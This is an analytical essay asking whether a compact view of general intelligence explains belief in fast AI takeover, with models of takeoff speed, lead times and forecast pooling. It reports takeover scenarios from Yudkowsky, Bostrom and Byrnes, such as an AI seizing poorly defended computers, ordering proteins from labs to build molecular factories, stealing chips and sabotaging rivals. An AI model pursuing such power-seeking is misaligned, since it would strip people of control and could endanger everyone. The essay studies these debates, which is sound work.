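# Whether one view of general intelligence explains belief in fast AI takeover, and what that means for combining forecasts

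## The three beliefs and the view said to lie behind them

A fast AI takeover is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence goes from modest ability to far beyond any human within days or months, outpaces every rival, and takes control of the world before anyone can stop it. The idea grew out of an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in the 1960s that a machine smarter than its designers would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a smarter one. The best-known discussion of the idea was an online argument in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The philosopher Nick Bostrom then developed the idea at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

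In the classic version, a small team works in obscurity on an AI program, a "brain in a box in a basement" in Yudkowsky's borrowed phrase. The team finds an insight that makes the program much better, and the improved program helps find further insights, which improve it again. Hanson doubts this story but gives one of its clearest statements in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). In his telling, the team and its AI start out tiny on a global scale, but within hours to months the AI outdoes the rest of the world combined in at least one key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself, and then takes over. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who finds the scenario broadly right, describes the usual ending in *Foom & Doom 1*, in which, barring some technical breakthrough, the AI would not care at all whether humans live, and they would soon die out.

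### Speed, concentration and defence

That story makes three claims, and they concern quite different matters.

*Foom* means an AI system's very fast rise from modest ability to far beyond human ability, in days to months. In the classic version, the system gets there by improving itself. *Takeoff* is a broader term for the passage from roughly human level to far beyond it, however long that takes. Bostrom, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts, called takeoffs slow if they last decades to centuries, moderate if they last months to years, and fast if they last minutes to days. These boundaries are loose, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Byrnes allows anything from zero to two years, but he counts from an earlier point, when the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant, and he does not think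 that foom requires self-improvement. Cottier and Shah, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, treat a sudden jump to human level and a sudden jump beyond it as separate hypotheses.

Progress can also be fast in calendar time without being discontinuous. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capability grows fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data, without large jumps relative to those inputs. But it allows for steep acceleration in calendar time, because AI systems that do research would increase those inputs. So a person can reject discontinuity and still expect foom. Capability could also grow quickly inside a laboratory for some time before it had much effect on the wider economy.

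A fast takeoff could leave power concentrated or widely spread. A *single decisive actor* is one AI system or project that ends up ahead of all others combined, and Bostrom calls the lasting outcome a "singleton". Yudkowsky, warning that he might have Hanson wrong, described him as expecting fast growth without such an actor. In that account, many AIs, each good in its own domain, trade knowledge and skills, so that the whole economy goes through a "collective FOOM" and the gains spread among all the trading partners. Hanson wrote in 2017 that believing in the classic scenario takes more than thinking that machines will become much smarter than people, or that a world full of them would grow much faster than ours. One must also think that a single, initially small team could outrun everybody else, including other teams like it. Concentration was also the subject of their in-person debate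 in 2011, on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first farmers or the first industrialists had.

An *unstoppable strike* is a takeover attempt that humans and other AIs can neither prevent nor reverse once it starts. Whether a strike is unstoppable depends as much on the defenders as on the attacker. Societies keep powerful organisations in check through law, competition, social norms and politics, and Hanson concedes that these might fail against an AI stronger than the rest of the world together. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects newer defences to hold. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In LeCun's chain, everyone has a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative AIs much as a spam filter blocks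 junk mail.

Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all competitors if its holder chooses to, involves both concentration and defence and can obscure the difference between them. One project might do most of the world's research and own most of its wealth, yet still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Conversely, if attack is much easier than defence, an actor well behind the leader might release an engineered pandemic that nobody can contain. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) does not specify the number of attackers. In its path to disaster, a self-improving "seed AI" leads through a takeoff to one or more superintelligences, which gain a decisive advantage over humanity and then, in a separate step, use it. Several AIs could therefore overpower humanity without any of them leading the others. Byrnes measures the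 advantage against all competitors, including other AIs, and treats the balance of offence and defence as outside his subject.

### One view with three parts

People seem to accept or reject these claims together. LeCun rejects all three in a single argument. He says that development will be gradual, that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that countermeasures will keep pace with attacks. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy bases his argument on AI systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and on existential risks that allow no second chance. Koçak and colleagues find that the two men agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about forecasts and causes, including how fast capability will arrive and whether the world could recover from a failure. These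 two podcast guests illustrate the pattern but don't establish that it holds for people in general.

One proposed reason that opinions on three such different matters go together is that they all follow from a single view of what general intelligence is. On the *compact view*, intelligence rests on a few principles, gives great power over the world, and can improve quickly once somebody has found those principles. On the rival *many-parts view*, intelligence is a large collection of separate skills and knowledge, which improve piece by piece across a whole economy. Both sides of the 2008 debate pointed to this issue. Yudkowsky asked how much of the AI problem "compresses to large insights" and how much is unavoidable detail. According to conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson considers a very fast takeoff very unlikely primarily because he disagrees with its proponents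 about how complex the human brain is.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) gives a wider, philosophical version of this diagnosis, tracing many disputes about AI to two mostly unstated conceptions of intelligence. Realists hold that intelligence is one universal capacity, by which very different systems can be compared. Pluralists hold that there are many capacities, each tied to its context, with no common measure. Realists see scaling curves as progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see the same curves as better performance on particular benchmarks, so they worry about different dangers. The argument is based on an interpretation of published research, not a survey of researchers, and it allows for mixed positions. Realism is a weaker claim than the compact view, since intelligence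 could be a single universal capacity and still take a century to improve.

The compact view also has separate parts. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses simulated scenarios to distinguish "powerful" from "quick". Where the remaining tasks are easy, even an agent acting at random soon finds something productive to do, and superintelligence gives a speed-up of only 1.8 times. It gives a large speed-up only when the space of hypotheses is big and noisy, which is also where a short timescale is hardest to assume. This is one model, and its numbers depend on how its builders set up the tasks, but it shows that a person could reasonably accept one part of the compact view and hesitate over another. The three parts also do not match the three beliefs one to one. Compactness, for example, bears on both how fast AI improves and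 whether a small team could get there alone.

### The eight combinations

If each belief is either accepted or rejected, there are eight possible positions.

| Foom | Single decisive actor | Unstoppable strike | What the person expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The classic scenario |
| Yes | Yes | No | One AI races ahead of everyone, but others can still block or undo an attempt to seize power |
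| Yes | No | Yes | Many AIs race ahead together, and no defence works against an attack by one or several of them |
| Yes | No | No | A collective foom with power spread widely and defences that hold |
| No | Yes | Yes | One project builds its lead over years and can then strike without effective resistance |
| No | Yes | No | One project slowly pulls ahead but remains open to checks |
| No | No | Yes | Gradual progress among many actors, with attack stronger than defence |
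| No | No | No | Gradual progress among many actors, with defences that hold |

An *off-diagonal position* accepts at least one of the three beliefs and rejects at least one other. Six of the eight rows are off-diagonal. The term is borrowed from two-by-two tables of yes-or-no answers, where people who answered both questions the same way fall on the diagonal. Opinions come in degrees, so the line between accepting and rejecting a belief is partly a choice.

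Even if most people fall in the top and bottom rows, the beliefs may not cluster. If only one person in ten accepts each belief, and the three answers are independent, 73% of people will still reject all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In that case, the share who accept all three is better evidence of clustering, because chance alone would make it only one in a thousand.

### Linked events and like-minded people

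Foom and a single decisive actor can go together in two ways, and it is easy to mistake one for the other.

Two beliefs can be linked through dependence between events in the world. A fast takeoff, or foom, makes a single decisive actor more likely because rivals have less time to catch up. A forecaster might put the chance of a single decisive actor at 80% if foom happens and 10% if it does not, even if they think foom is almost impossible. Beliefs can also be linked through correlation between people. *Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together across a group, from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). If forecasters who give foom a high probability also tend to give a single decisive actor a high probability, their beliefs correlate.

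Events can depend on each other without forecasters' estimates of them being correlated, and vice versa. Suppose a hundred forecasters all put foom at 10% and share the two conditional figures above. Each then puts the chance of a single actor taking over at 17% (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). The events depend strongly on each other, but the estimates show no correlation because everyone agrees. Now suppose pessimists give a 70% chance to both a cold winter in Norway and the fall of a government in Peru, while optimists give both 30%. These estimates correlate perfectly, although the events are unrelated.

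Dependence between events can also produce correlation between people. Suppose the conditional figures stay the same, but half the forecasters give foom 50% and the other half 5%. The first group must then give a single actor 45%, and the second 13.5%. One step of reasoning, from speed to concentration, is enough to make their beliefs cluster, without any theory of intelligence. This is a serious alternative to the compact-view explanation, and the step need not be logically certain. Cottier and Shah map many such steps between hypotheses about AI, and caution that their arrows stand for soft relations and flows of evidence.

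### Common cause and odds

The compact-view explanation posits a *common cause*, a factor that produces several others and so makes them correlated, with the correlation vanishing once the factor is held fixed. Pick a person at random. Let G stand for whether that person holds the compact view, and A, B and C for their accepting foom, a single decisive actor and an unstoppable strike. The condition is

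$$P(A,B,C \mid G) = P(A \mid G)\,P(B \mid G)\,P(C \mid G)$$

and the same must hold among people who do not share the view. In words: once you know where someone stands on intelligence, learning that they expect foom gives you no further hint about whether they expect a single winner. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

Suppose half of a group holds the compact view. Its holders accept each belief with probability 0.8, the others with probability 0.1, and within each half the three answers are independent. Over the whole group, 45% accept any given belief. If the beliefs were unrelated, about 9% would accept all three (0.45 cubed), but the actual share is nearly 26%. The excess comes entirely from combining the two halves and is absent within each. If the answers were still correlated within the halves, something else would have to link them, such as the step from speed to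 concentration.

Koçak and colleagues draw a similar distinction for arguments. They call a disagreement "derivative" if it would disappear once people settled another, its "root". On the compact-view account, disagreement about intelligence is the root, and disagreements about speed, winners and defences are derivative. Koçak and colleagues compare the reasons speakers give but make no claim about why speakers give them. A vanishing correlation would not show why people hold these beliefs either. People might adopt the compact view because they already accept the scenario, or pick up both from the same friends.

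The source of a belief matters to anyone who wants to use other people's forecasts as evidence. This is easy to see with *odds*, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1:1, 80% is 4:1 and 10% is 1:9. Yudkowsky gives the example of a perfectly rational machine that reports an 80% chance that a fair coin came up heads. The odds of heads started at 1:1, so the machine must have seen evidence that favours heads by 4:1. When two such machines each report 80%, the odds multiply to 16:1, or about 94%, if they saw separate evidence, but stay at 4:1 if they saw the same evidence. Similarly, ten forecasters who expect a fast takeover might deserve the weight of ten independent judgements, or of not much more than one, depending on how much of their evidence is shared.

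Do people hold the three beliefs together more often than we would expect from how common each one is? If they do, is that because of a view of intelligence, because reasoning leads from one belief to the next, or because people are influenced by those around them? And how should the answer change *pooling*, which means combining several people's probabilities into one?

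## How a compact view of intelligence leads to all three beliefs

Yudkowsky's case for foom begins with reinvestment. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), an essay from his debate with Hanson, he compares a self-improving AI to a bond whose owner uses the interest to buy more bonds. If the owner spends the interest instead, total earnings grow in a straight line. With reinvestment, the holding y grows in proportion to its own size, at a rate of return m:

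$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y, \qquad y = y_0\,e^{mt}$$

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence on Earth has so far grown without fully reinvesting its gains in the process that produces them. Evolution improved hominid brains but did not become better at evolving them, and people have accumulated knowledge and tools while their brains stayed much the same. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be improving the same system that makes the improvements. Yudkowsky expects such an AI either to run out of improvements quickly or to "go foom", meaning that its intelligence would grow explosively. Gradual growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thinks is unlikely.

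One commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can calculate the curve, nobody can rule out a takeoff of moderate speed. Another pointed out that m can take any value, with no line between fast and slow. Yudkowsky replied to the first that the speeds people would call moderate are a narrow band in an enormous range, so "the AI will not hit the human timescale keyhole". His argument works only if all speeds in the range are about equally plausible beforehand. But humans will do the early work on AI and build its hardware, which ties its pace to theirs at least at the start.

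In his account, sudden jumps can come from added hardware as well as from self-improvement. He imagines an AI on a thousand processors that needs fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents many legally. Even if ten thousand times the hardware makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement also runs on the larger hardware. Processors also perform billions of steps a second, while neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Once somebody knows how to program thought, existing machines could therefore run it very fast.

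In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the question as how much extra thinking an AI gets back from the thinking it puts into improving itself. He borrowed the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron in a chain reaction produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. With the same k from immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling takes about 1,156 generations in both cases (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.0006), so the difference is due entirely to how long a generation lasts. An AI's growth would likewise depend on how much each round of improvement returns and how long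 the round takes. A round of rewriting code is shorter than one that requires building chip factories.

People disagree about where AI falls on this scale. If each further gain takes exponentially more work, k is below 1 and self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, AI speeds up growth gradually and no single system contributes much. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson, but he himself thinks that k is well above 1 and that the rounds are short.

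His main evidence is that evolution, a blind and wasteful process, does not seem to have needed ten times as long for each successive improvement in hominid brains. He adds that the human mind is badly designed for much of what people now do with it, which leaves a lot of room for better minds. He expects better design to matter more than greater size or speed, and size or speed to matter more than extra minds of the same kind, since no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. If design matters most and intelligence is compact, changing a few algorithms can be worth more than adding an economy's worth of workers.

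The AI gains power over the world through technology. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, it works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the results to build molecular factories. Some of these laboratories deliver within seventy-two hours. His argument does not depend on this route, because something smarter than any human would look for options that people have not thought of, so any list of what it could do is probably too short. He partly concedes that this makes the argument hard to test, since people could appeal to unknown options just as easily if none existed.

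### Generality as a threshold

A sharper version of the compact view treats general intelligence as something that a system either has or lacks. It compares general intelligence to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. A machine needs only a few simple parts to be Turing complete, but one that falls just short can never run all the programs that the others can. On this account, general intelligence is a single procedure for planning with any new abstraction, including one the system has just invented. For example, a person who hears the rules of an unfamiliar game can work out a strategy before playing it, while most animals have to learn by trial and error.

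If that is right, an AI could accumulate specialised skills for years and look impressive while lacking the procedure. When training produced it, the system would already have far more knowledge and computing power than a minimal general intelligence needs, so its ability could jump within a single training run. The jump need not be instant, since humans went on hunting and gathering for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. But a weak general intelligence would behave mostly like the specialised system around it, so its developers might not notice that it had become general.

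One problem with the analogy to computers is that general-purpose computers passed the Turing threshold decades ago, and people have since combined them with many planning algorithms without any such leap. There can also be warning signs before a threshold. For example, the sum a + ar + ar² + … equals a/(1 − r), which is 2a when r is 0.5, 5a when it is 0.8 and 10a when it is 0.9, and which grows without limit as r approaches 1. The threshold at 1 is real, but anyone watching the sum as r rose would see it climb steeply beforehand.

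On the compact view, humans have already passed the threshold, yet no individual human can take over the world. Generality alone would therefore give an AI roughly human abilities. Any advantage beyond that has to come from its speed, memory, number of copies or quality of design.

### Byrnes's derivation

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the compact view. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" missing from large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that somebody will eventually find it. He estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead expected these models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

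His evidence that such a core exists is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns vision, language and everything else from experience. Even if he is wrong about the cortex, the brain's design cannot be very long, because some 25,000 genes must specify the whole brain along with the rest of the body. With that one design, humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.

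This is good evidence that a short recipe for general intelligence is possible. It is little help in judging how hard the recipe is to find, and Byrnes accepts that decades of well-funded work have failed to find it. He points to the study of cause and effect, where a simple framework ended decades of confusion among researchers.

Byrnes guesses that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027*, by his account, puts the figure in the millions. He expects the gap to be small because a brain-like system has to work things out for itself, so it would look unimpressive until it had overcome nearly every obstacle on the way to superintelligence. Language models instead imitate human text, which makes them useful early but, he thinks, hard to push far beyond what people already know. He compares a brain-like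 system to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a great deal of work, but getting it far beyond that takes little more.

He also thinks human-level AI could run on something like one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer, and could even train on it from scratch. Training would take less than a thousandth of the computation that went into leading language models in 2022, or less than about 2 × 10²² operations if GPT-4 is the benchmark. He bases this estimate on his opinions about what the brain computes and does not defend it in the essay. In practice, he expects researchers to use perhaps ten data-centre chips and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

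Byrnes arrives at his estimate of zero to two years because he expects little research and short training runs. The low end is possible because a system might first look relevant and then reach superintelligence in the same week, during a single training run. He doubts that anyone would release a product in between, because the developers would not need revenue to pay for hardware, and an engineer preparing a launch could be making the next version much better instead.

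None of this requires the AI to improve itself. To explain why, Byrnes uses a relation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

*Optimisation power* is the quality-adjusted effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent by a given amount. Progress can be fast because optimisation power is high or because recalcitrance is low. If 20 person-years of work separate an early system from superintelligence, twenty people can close the gap in a year. If the gap is two million person-years, closing it in a year takes the equivalent of two million researchers, which in practice only AI systems that do research could supply. Byrnes has the small gap in mind, while those who expect a fast takeoff from language models have in mind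 something like the large one.

The same relation shows what self-improvement would add. If an AI supplies the optimisation power itself, in proportion to its intelligence, and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, like Yudkowsky's bond. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. Byrnes thinks self-improvement would shorten only the last part of an already short period, whereas Yudkowsky puts much more weight on AI doing AI research. Byrnes replies that by the time an AI is that good at research, it already has the general competence that people are arguing about.

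*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed, mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon hold it back. Byrnes's general answer to such arguments is that a slow takeoff would require something that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he cannot think what that would be.

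In a long reply beneath Byrnes's essay, a commenter suggests efficiency as a candidate. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm might need a thousand times more computation than a brain does, but people would run them anyway, on huge clusters and in combination with language models. On this account, somebody would automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter also points out that a 30-page guide could convey much of how modern language models work, even though developing them took many years of research. An algorithm can be short and still take a long time to get right, so compactness alone does not imply quick improvement. To fill this gap in the derivation, Byrnes needs his separate claim that nearly all the difficulty comes before the first impressive result.

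The last step connects the speed of AI progress to an AI's power. Byrnes uses the term *free energy* for unexploited opportunities that an AI could use to gain power or influence. It includes profits nobody has made, chips nobody has secured or hacked, and people nobody has manipulated or protected from manipulation. A superintelligence may find a great deal of free energy where a human would find none. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these opportunities before a dangerous one arrives. Byrnes thinks too many would appear too quickly for that to work. In his view, even if mediocre AIs spread around the world for five years first, a far more capable system would then arrive and find opportunities they had missed. It could outbid or crush them, and so would have a decisive strategic advantage.

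He adds that splitting the climb into three or five stages would not help, because at least one stage would still release enough free energy to overwhelm everything before it. His claim depends on how large each stage is. If the whole climb multiplies ability by 1,000, three equal stages would each multiply it by 10, five by about 4, and ten by about 2. A tenfold advantage over the rest of the world might well be decisive, but it is much less clear that a twofold one would be.

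### Lead times

Bostrom's argument for a single winner depends on whether the takeoff is shorter than the leader's head start. If it is, the first project finishes its takeoff before the second begins.

Suppose that one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, that both follow the same path, and that ability grows 1,000-fold over the takeoff at a steady percentage rate. If the takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes at the end of month two and the rival does not start until the end of month six. If it lasts three years, both are in the middle of it together for two and a half years. For a lead L and a takeoff of length T, the leader's advantage when it finishes is

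$$1000^{\,L/T} \quad \text{if } L < T, \qquad 1000 \quad \text{if } L \ge T$$

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage in ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Four months away from starting | 1,000 times |
| 1 year | Halfway through | About 32 times |
| 3 years | Five-sixths of the way through | About 3 times |

The lead is six months in every row, so the differences between rows come only from the takeoff's speed. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a rival only seven days behind. If ability rises sharply near the end of the takeoff, a seven-day lead can put the leader far enough ahead to shut down or restrict every competitor. He also gives an example he considers too extreme to be plausible, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence five seconds after someone finds it, and nobody else is likely to find it in those five seconds.

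The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If the rival can copy each advance after a month, the effective lead is one month, however far ahead the leader was at first. The leader's advantage then depends on how fast the takeoff is compared with copying. It falls from 1,000 times to about 32 in the two-month takeoff, and to about 1.2 in the three-year takeoff.

Yudkowsky argued that copying would be slow. In an essay from his published debate with Hanson, he pointed out that AI programs of the time hardly ever exchanged what they had learned. Two AIs that form separate concepts of the same apple in effect think in different languages, even if they run identical code. If their designs differ, trading improvements is harder still, and each AI keeps most of what it gains. In 2013 he compared this to hominids, who pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic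 improvements could not cross over to them. Knowledge does pass between countries, which is how China could grow faster than Australia by catching up. By then the rapid progress of open-source chess programs had moved him some way towards Hanson's view, although he still thought a single winner more likely.

This argument depends on how AI systems are built, and compactness could weaken it. If intelligence comes down to a few principles, a rival might need only a description of them rather than the leader's trained system.

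### From the parts of the view to the beliefs

The three parts of the compact view support the beliefs unevenly.

| Part of the view | Foom | Single decisive actor | Unstoppable strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few principles are enough | Few discoveries separate modest from superhuman ability | A small team could make them alone | Little direct support |
| Intelligence gives great power | The AI can obtain more hardware for itself | A lead in intelligence becomes a lead in wealth and weapons | The attacker finds methods that nobody has prepared for |
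| Improvement is quick once someone finds the principles | Direct support | Rivals have no time to catch up | Defenders have no time to adapt |

Each belief also depends on premises that the view does not contain. Foom requires that no slow process, such as experiments or chip production, holds the system back, and that its developers do not deliberately do so. Byrnes accepts that a group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could use some of that lead for careful testing, but he expects the resulting delay to last months at most.

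For a single actor to become decisive, its lead must last longer than the takeoff, competitors must copy little of its work, and its system must stay unified as it grows. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more of this than their debate might suggest. Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how unequal competitors' results are. Results are more unequal when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins bring resources for later ones, and less unequal when information leaks and when competitors share standards. Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some of his own. The dependence on "a few crucial choices" is the compact view in an economist's terms, but it is only one of the factors Hanson listed.

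An unstoppable strike requires enough opportunities that nobody has exploited and defenders have not closed off by the time the attacker appears. The attacker must also be able to survive afterwards. If humans die, something else must run the power stations and chip factories, which is a common reason for doubting that an AI would kill everyone. Byrnes believes that AIs could rebuild what they needed after very little preparation, especially if existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. The AI must also want to strike, and Yudkowsky stresses that a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals.

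The table's bottom row matters for the common-cause explanation because, in these arguments, the compact view leads first to an expectation of speed, which then provides much of the support for the other two beliefs. If two people both hold the compact view but disagree about whether slow experiments would delay an AI, the one who expects delay has reason to doubt foom, and therefore less reason to expect a single winner or a defenceless world. The beliefs should still correlate to some extent among people who share the view, so the view would not be a pure common cause.

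### Cheap AI and many builders

The same features that make takeoff fast in Byrnes's account also make AI hard to monopolise. Once people know the new method, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He uses this estimate to explain his pessimism about regulation, since governments cannot watch that many small groups. But these actors are also potential rivals to one another.

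A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose several projects each reach the start of takeoff at a random time within the same ten years, independently of one another. The average gap between the first and the second is ten years divided by one more than the number of projects. That is 20 months with five projects and a little over four hours with 20,000. In the second case, even if takeoff took only two months, many other projects would start theirs before the first finished.

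But Byrnes's number applies only after the method is known, and the first group might finish before that. This is more plausible the shorter the takeoff, which he puts at zero to two years. If a single training run of a couple of weeks is enough, the group has to keep its final insight secret only for those weeks. If takeoff lasts two years, it has to keep the secret that long in a field where, as he describes it, researchers work on small models and publish their papers and code openly. Leaks would also bring more people to the problem, so he expects publicity to make takeoff sharper, although it would also shorten the leader's lead.

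His other answer is that the first AI to steal some chips becomes more capable, which helps it steal more, and that it can also sabotage competitors. It might therefore turn a lead of days into a permanent one. But this requires a further assumption, that an early advantage compounds easily even when many others are close behind, and neither a short genome nor a uniform cortex supports it. Belief in a single decisive actor follows less directly from the compact view than the other two beliefs do.

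Even if AIs copied each other's improvements too quickly for one to pull ahead, Yudkowsky would not expect humans to be safe. In 2008 he argued that a foom shared among many AIs would still leave people behind. AIs might trade improvements with one another, but nobody could install them in a human brain, whose neurons would still run at about a hundred cycles a second. He compared humanity to a country in which no one can invest.

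Yudkowsky's more recent case relies less on the lone team. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present techniques would kill everyone, whichever company or country built it. In their illustrative story, a large company builds the AI with an enormous amount of hardware, so the argument doesn't depend on a small team or an undiscovered insight. They keep the older claims that intelligence far above the human level gives overwhelming power and that humanity would not get a second try. A reader could accept both claims and still think that intelligence is complicated and expensive to build.

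## The opposing view that intelligence is many separate skills

Hanson rejects foom because he doubts that intelligence is a single thing an AI could improve. In "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. On this definition, a mind gets smarter only by getting better at particular tasks, just as a school's average mark goes up only when particular pupils do better in particular subjects.

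Hanson thinks brains and computers both do mental tasks by combining *modules*, parts that each do some narrower job. Evolution gave humans a large stock of good modules, and programmers have been building up libraries of software modules for about seventy years. Software is fragile, so much of their work is making slightly different versions of old modules for new settings. He guesses that a system needs thousands of good modules to do well across a wide range of tasks.

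He compares believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. They might imagine a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and waves it about in the city square until everyone submits. Real industry turned out to be thousands of inventions, used in thousands of places by thousands of people.

Hanson worked in AI research for nine years, until about 1994, and says he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another. This counts against a reply that a believer in the compact view could make, that some single design might matter more than all the details. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), he likens brains to ecosystems, cities and economies, where overall design matters less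 than "a mass of capable detail". He called a follow-up to the 2014 post "Irreducible Detail". The *Age of Em* passage gives fifteen arguments against a local explosion in a single paragraph. One reader complained that the works it cites support them much less strongly than Hanson's wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

Byrnes gives the compact side's main reply, which is that one short design, the human brain's, handles all these tasks, whereas nobody could fit the plans for industry in a short document. He can accept that an adult's brain contains thousands of specialised skills, because if one learning algorithm produces them, a better one would improve them all.

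Hanson describes the brain as full of modules from evolution, which is close to a position in psychology that the philosophers Woodward and Cowie dispute. They accept that the brain has components that work on different principles, but deny that the mind is "massively modular", with more or less independent organs that each do one kind of task and develop largely under genetic control. If they are right, specialised parts in an adult brain are weak evidence that an engineer would have to build each part separately.

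Hanson answers first that he thinks learning also divides into parts, so a project could become much better at learning only by improving at hundreds of specific kinds of it. Second, he says that humans are bad at most mental tasks their ancestors had no use for. A pocket calculator, for example, beats everyone at long division. But people designed the calculator. Hanson's first answer also assumes much of what is in dispute, because Byrnes thinks the cortex is a general learning algorithm.

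### A general factor without a general ability

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in schoolchildren's results in 1904 and proposed that a single general factor, *g*, explained it. Advocates of the compact view sometimes cite *g* as evidence that intelligence is one thing. Hanson replies briefly that a general factor would appear even if people's modules varied independently.

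Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, had worked this out almost a century earlier. In his *sampling model*, the mind has many independent abilities and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same abilities, even if no ability is common to every test.

Suppose there are just three skills, which vary from person to person independently and by the same amount. Each task uses two of them, and a person's score is the sum of the two.

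| Task | Vocabulary | Memory | Spatial imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a crossword | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finding the way back through a strange city | No | Yes | Yes |
| Describing a building over the telephone | Yes | No | Yes |

If each skill has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 2. Any two tasks share one skill, so their scores have a covariance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The sum of the three scores accounts for two-thirds of the variation in each, and it would look very much like general ability. But no skill contributes to all three tasks, and the sum just measures how good someone's skills are on average, which is how Hanson defines intelligence.

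In general, if task *i* uses $n_i$ abilities, task *j* uses $n_j$, and they have $n_{ij}$ in common, the correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i\,n_j}}$$

Now suppose there are 1,000 abilities and each task uses 300 of them at random. Two tasks will share about 90, so they will correlate at about 0.3. If each task uses 600, they will share about 360 and correlate at about 0.6. For random draws from N abilities, the expected overlap is $n_i n_j / N$, which makes the correlation

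$$r_{ij} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n_i}{N}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n_j}{N}}$$

On this account, the correlation between two tasks is the product of two numbers, one for each task. A single general ability that influenced each task to a different degree would produce exactly the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the correlations alone which account is right.

The two accounts differ on what happens when someone improves the system. If every task depends on one ability, improving that ability helps with every task. If there are 1,000 independent abilities and a team improves ten of them, a task that uses 300 will typically benefit from three of the improvements. That is about 1% of the gain the task would get if the team improved all 1,000.

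Thomson's model shows that *g* can arise without a general ability, but not that human abilities are independent. Hanson cites a 2012 study by Hampshire and colleagues as evidence that many distinct modules contribute to each task. *g* may also tell us little about the compact view either way, because correlations between test scores reflect differences between people. If everyone had the same learning algorithm, it would add nothing to those correlations, even if it produced nearly all of their abilities.

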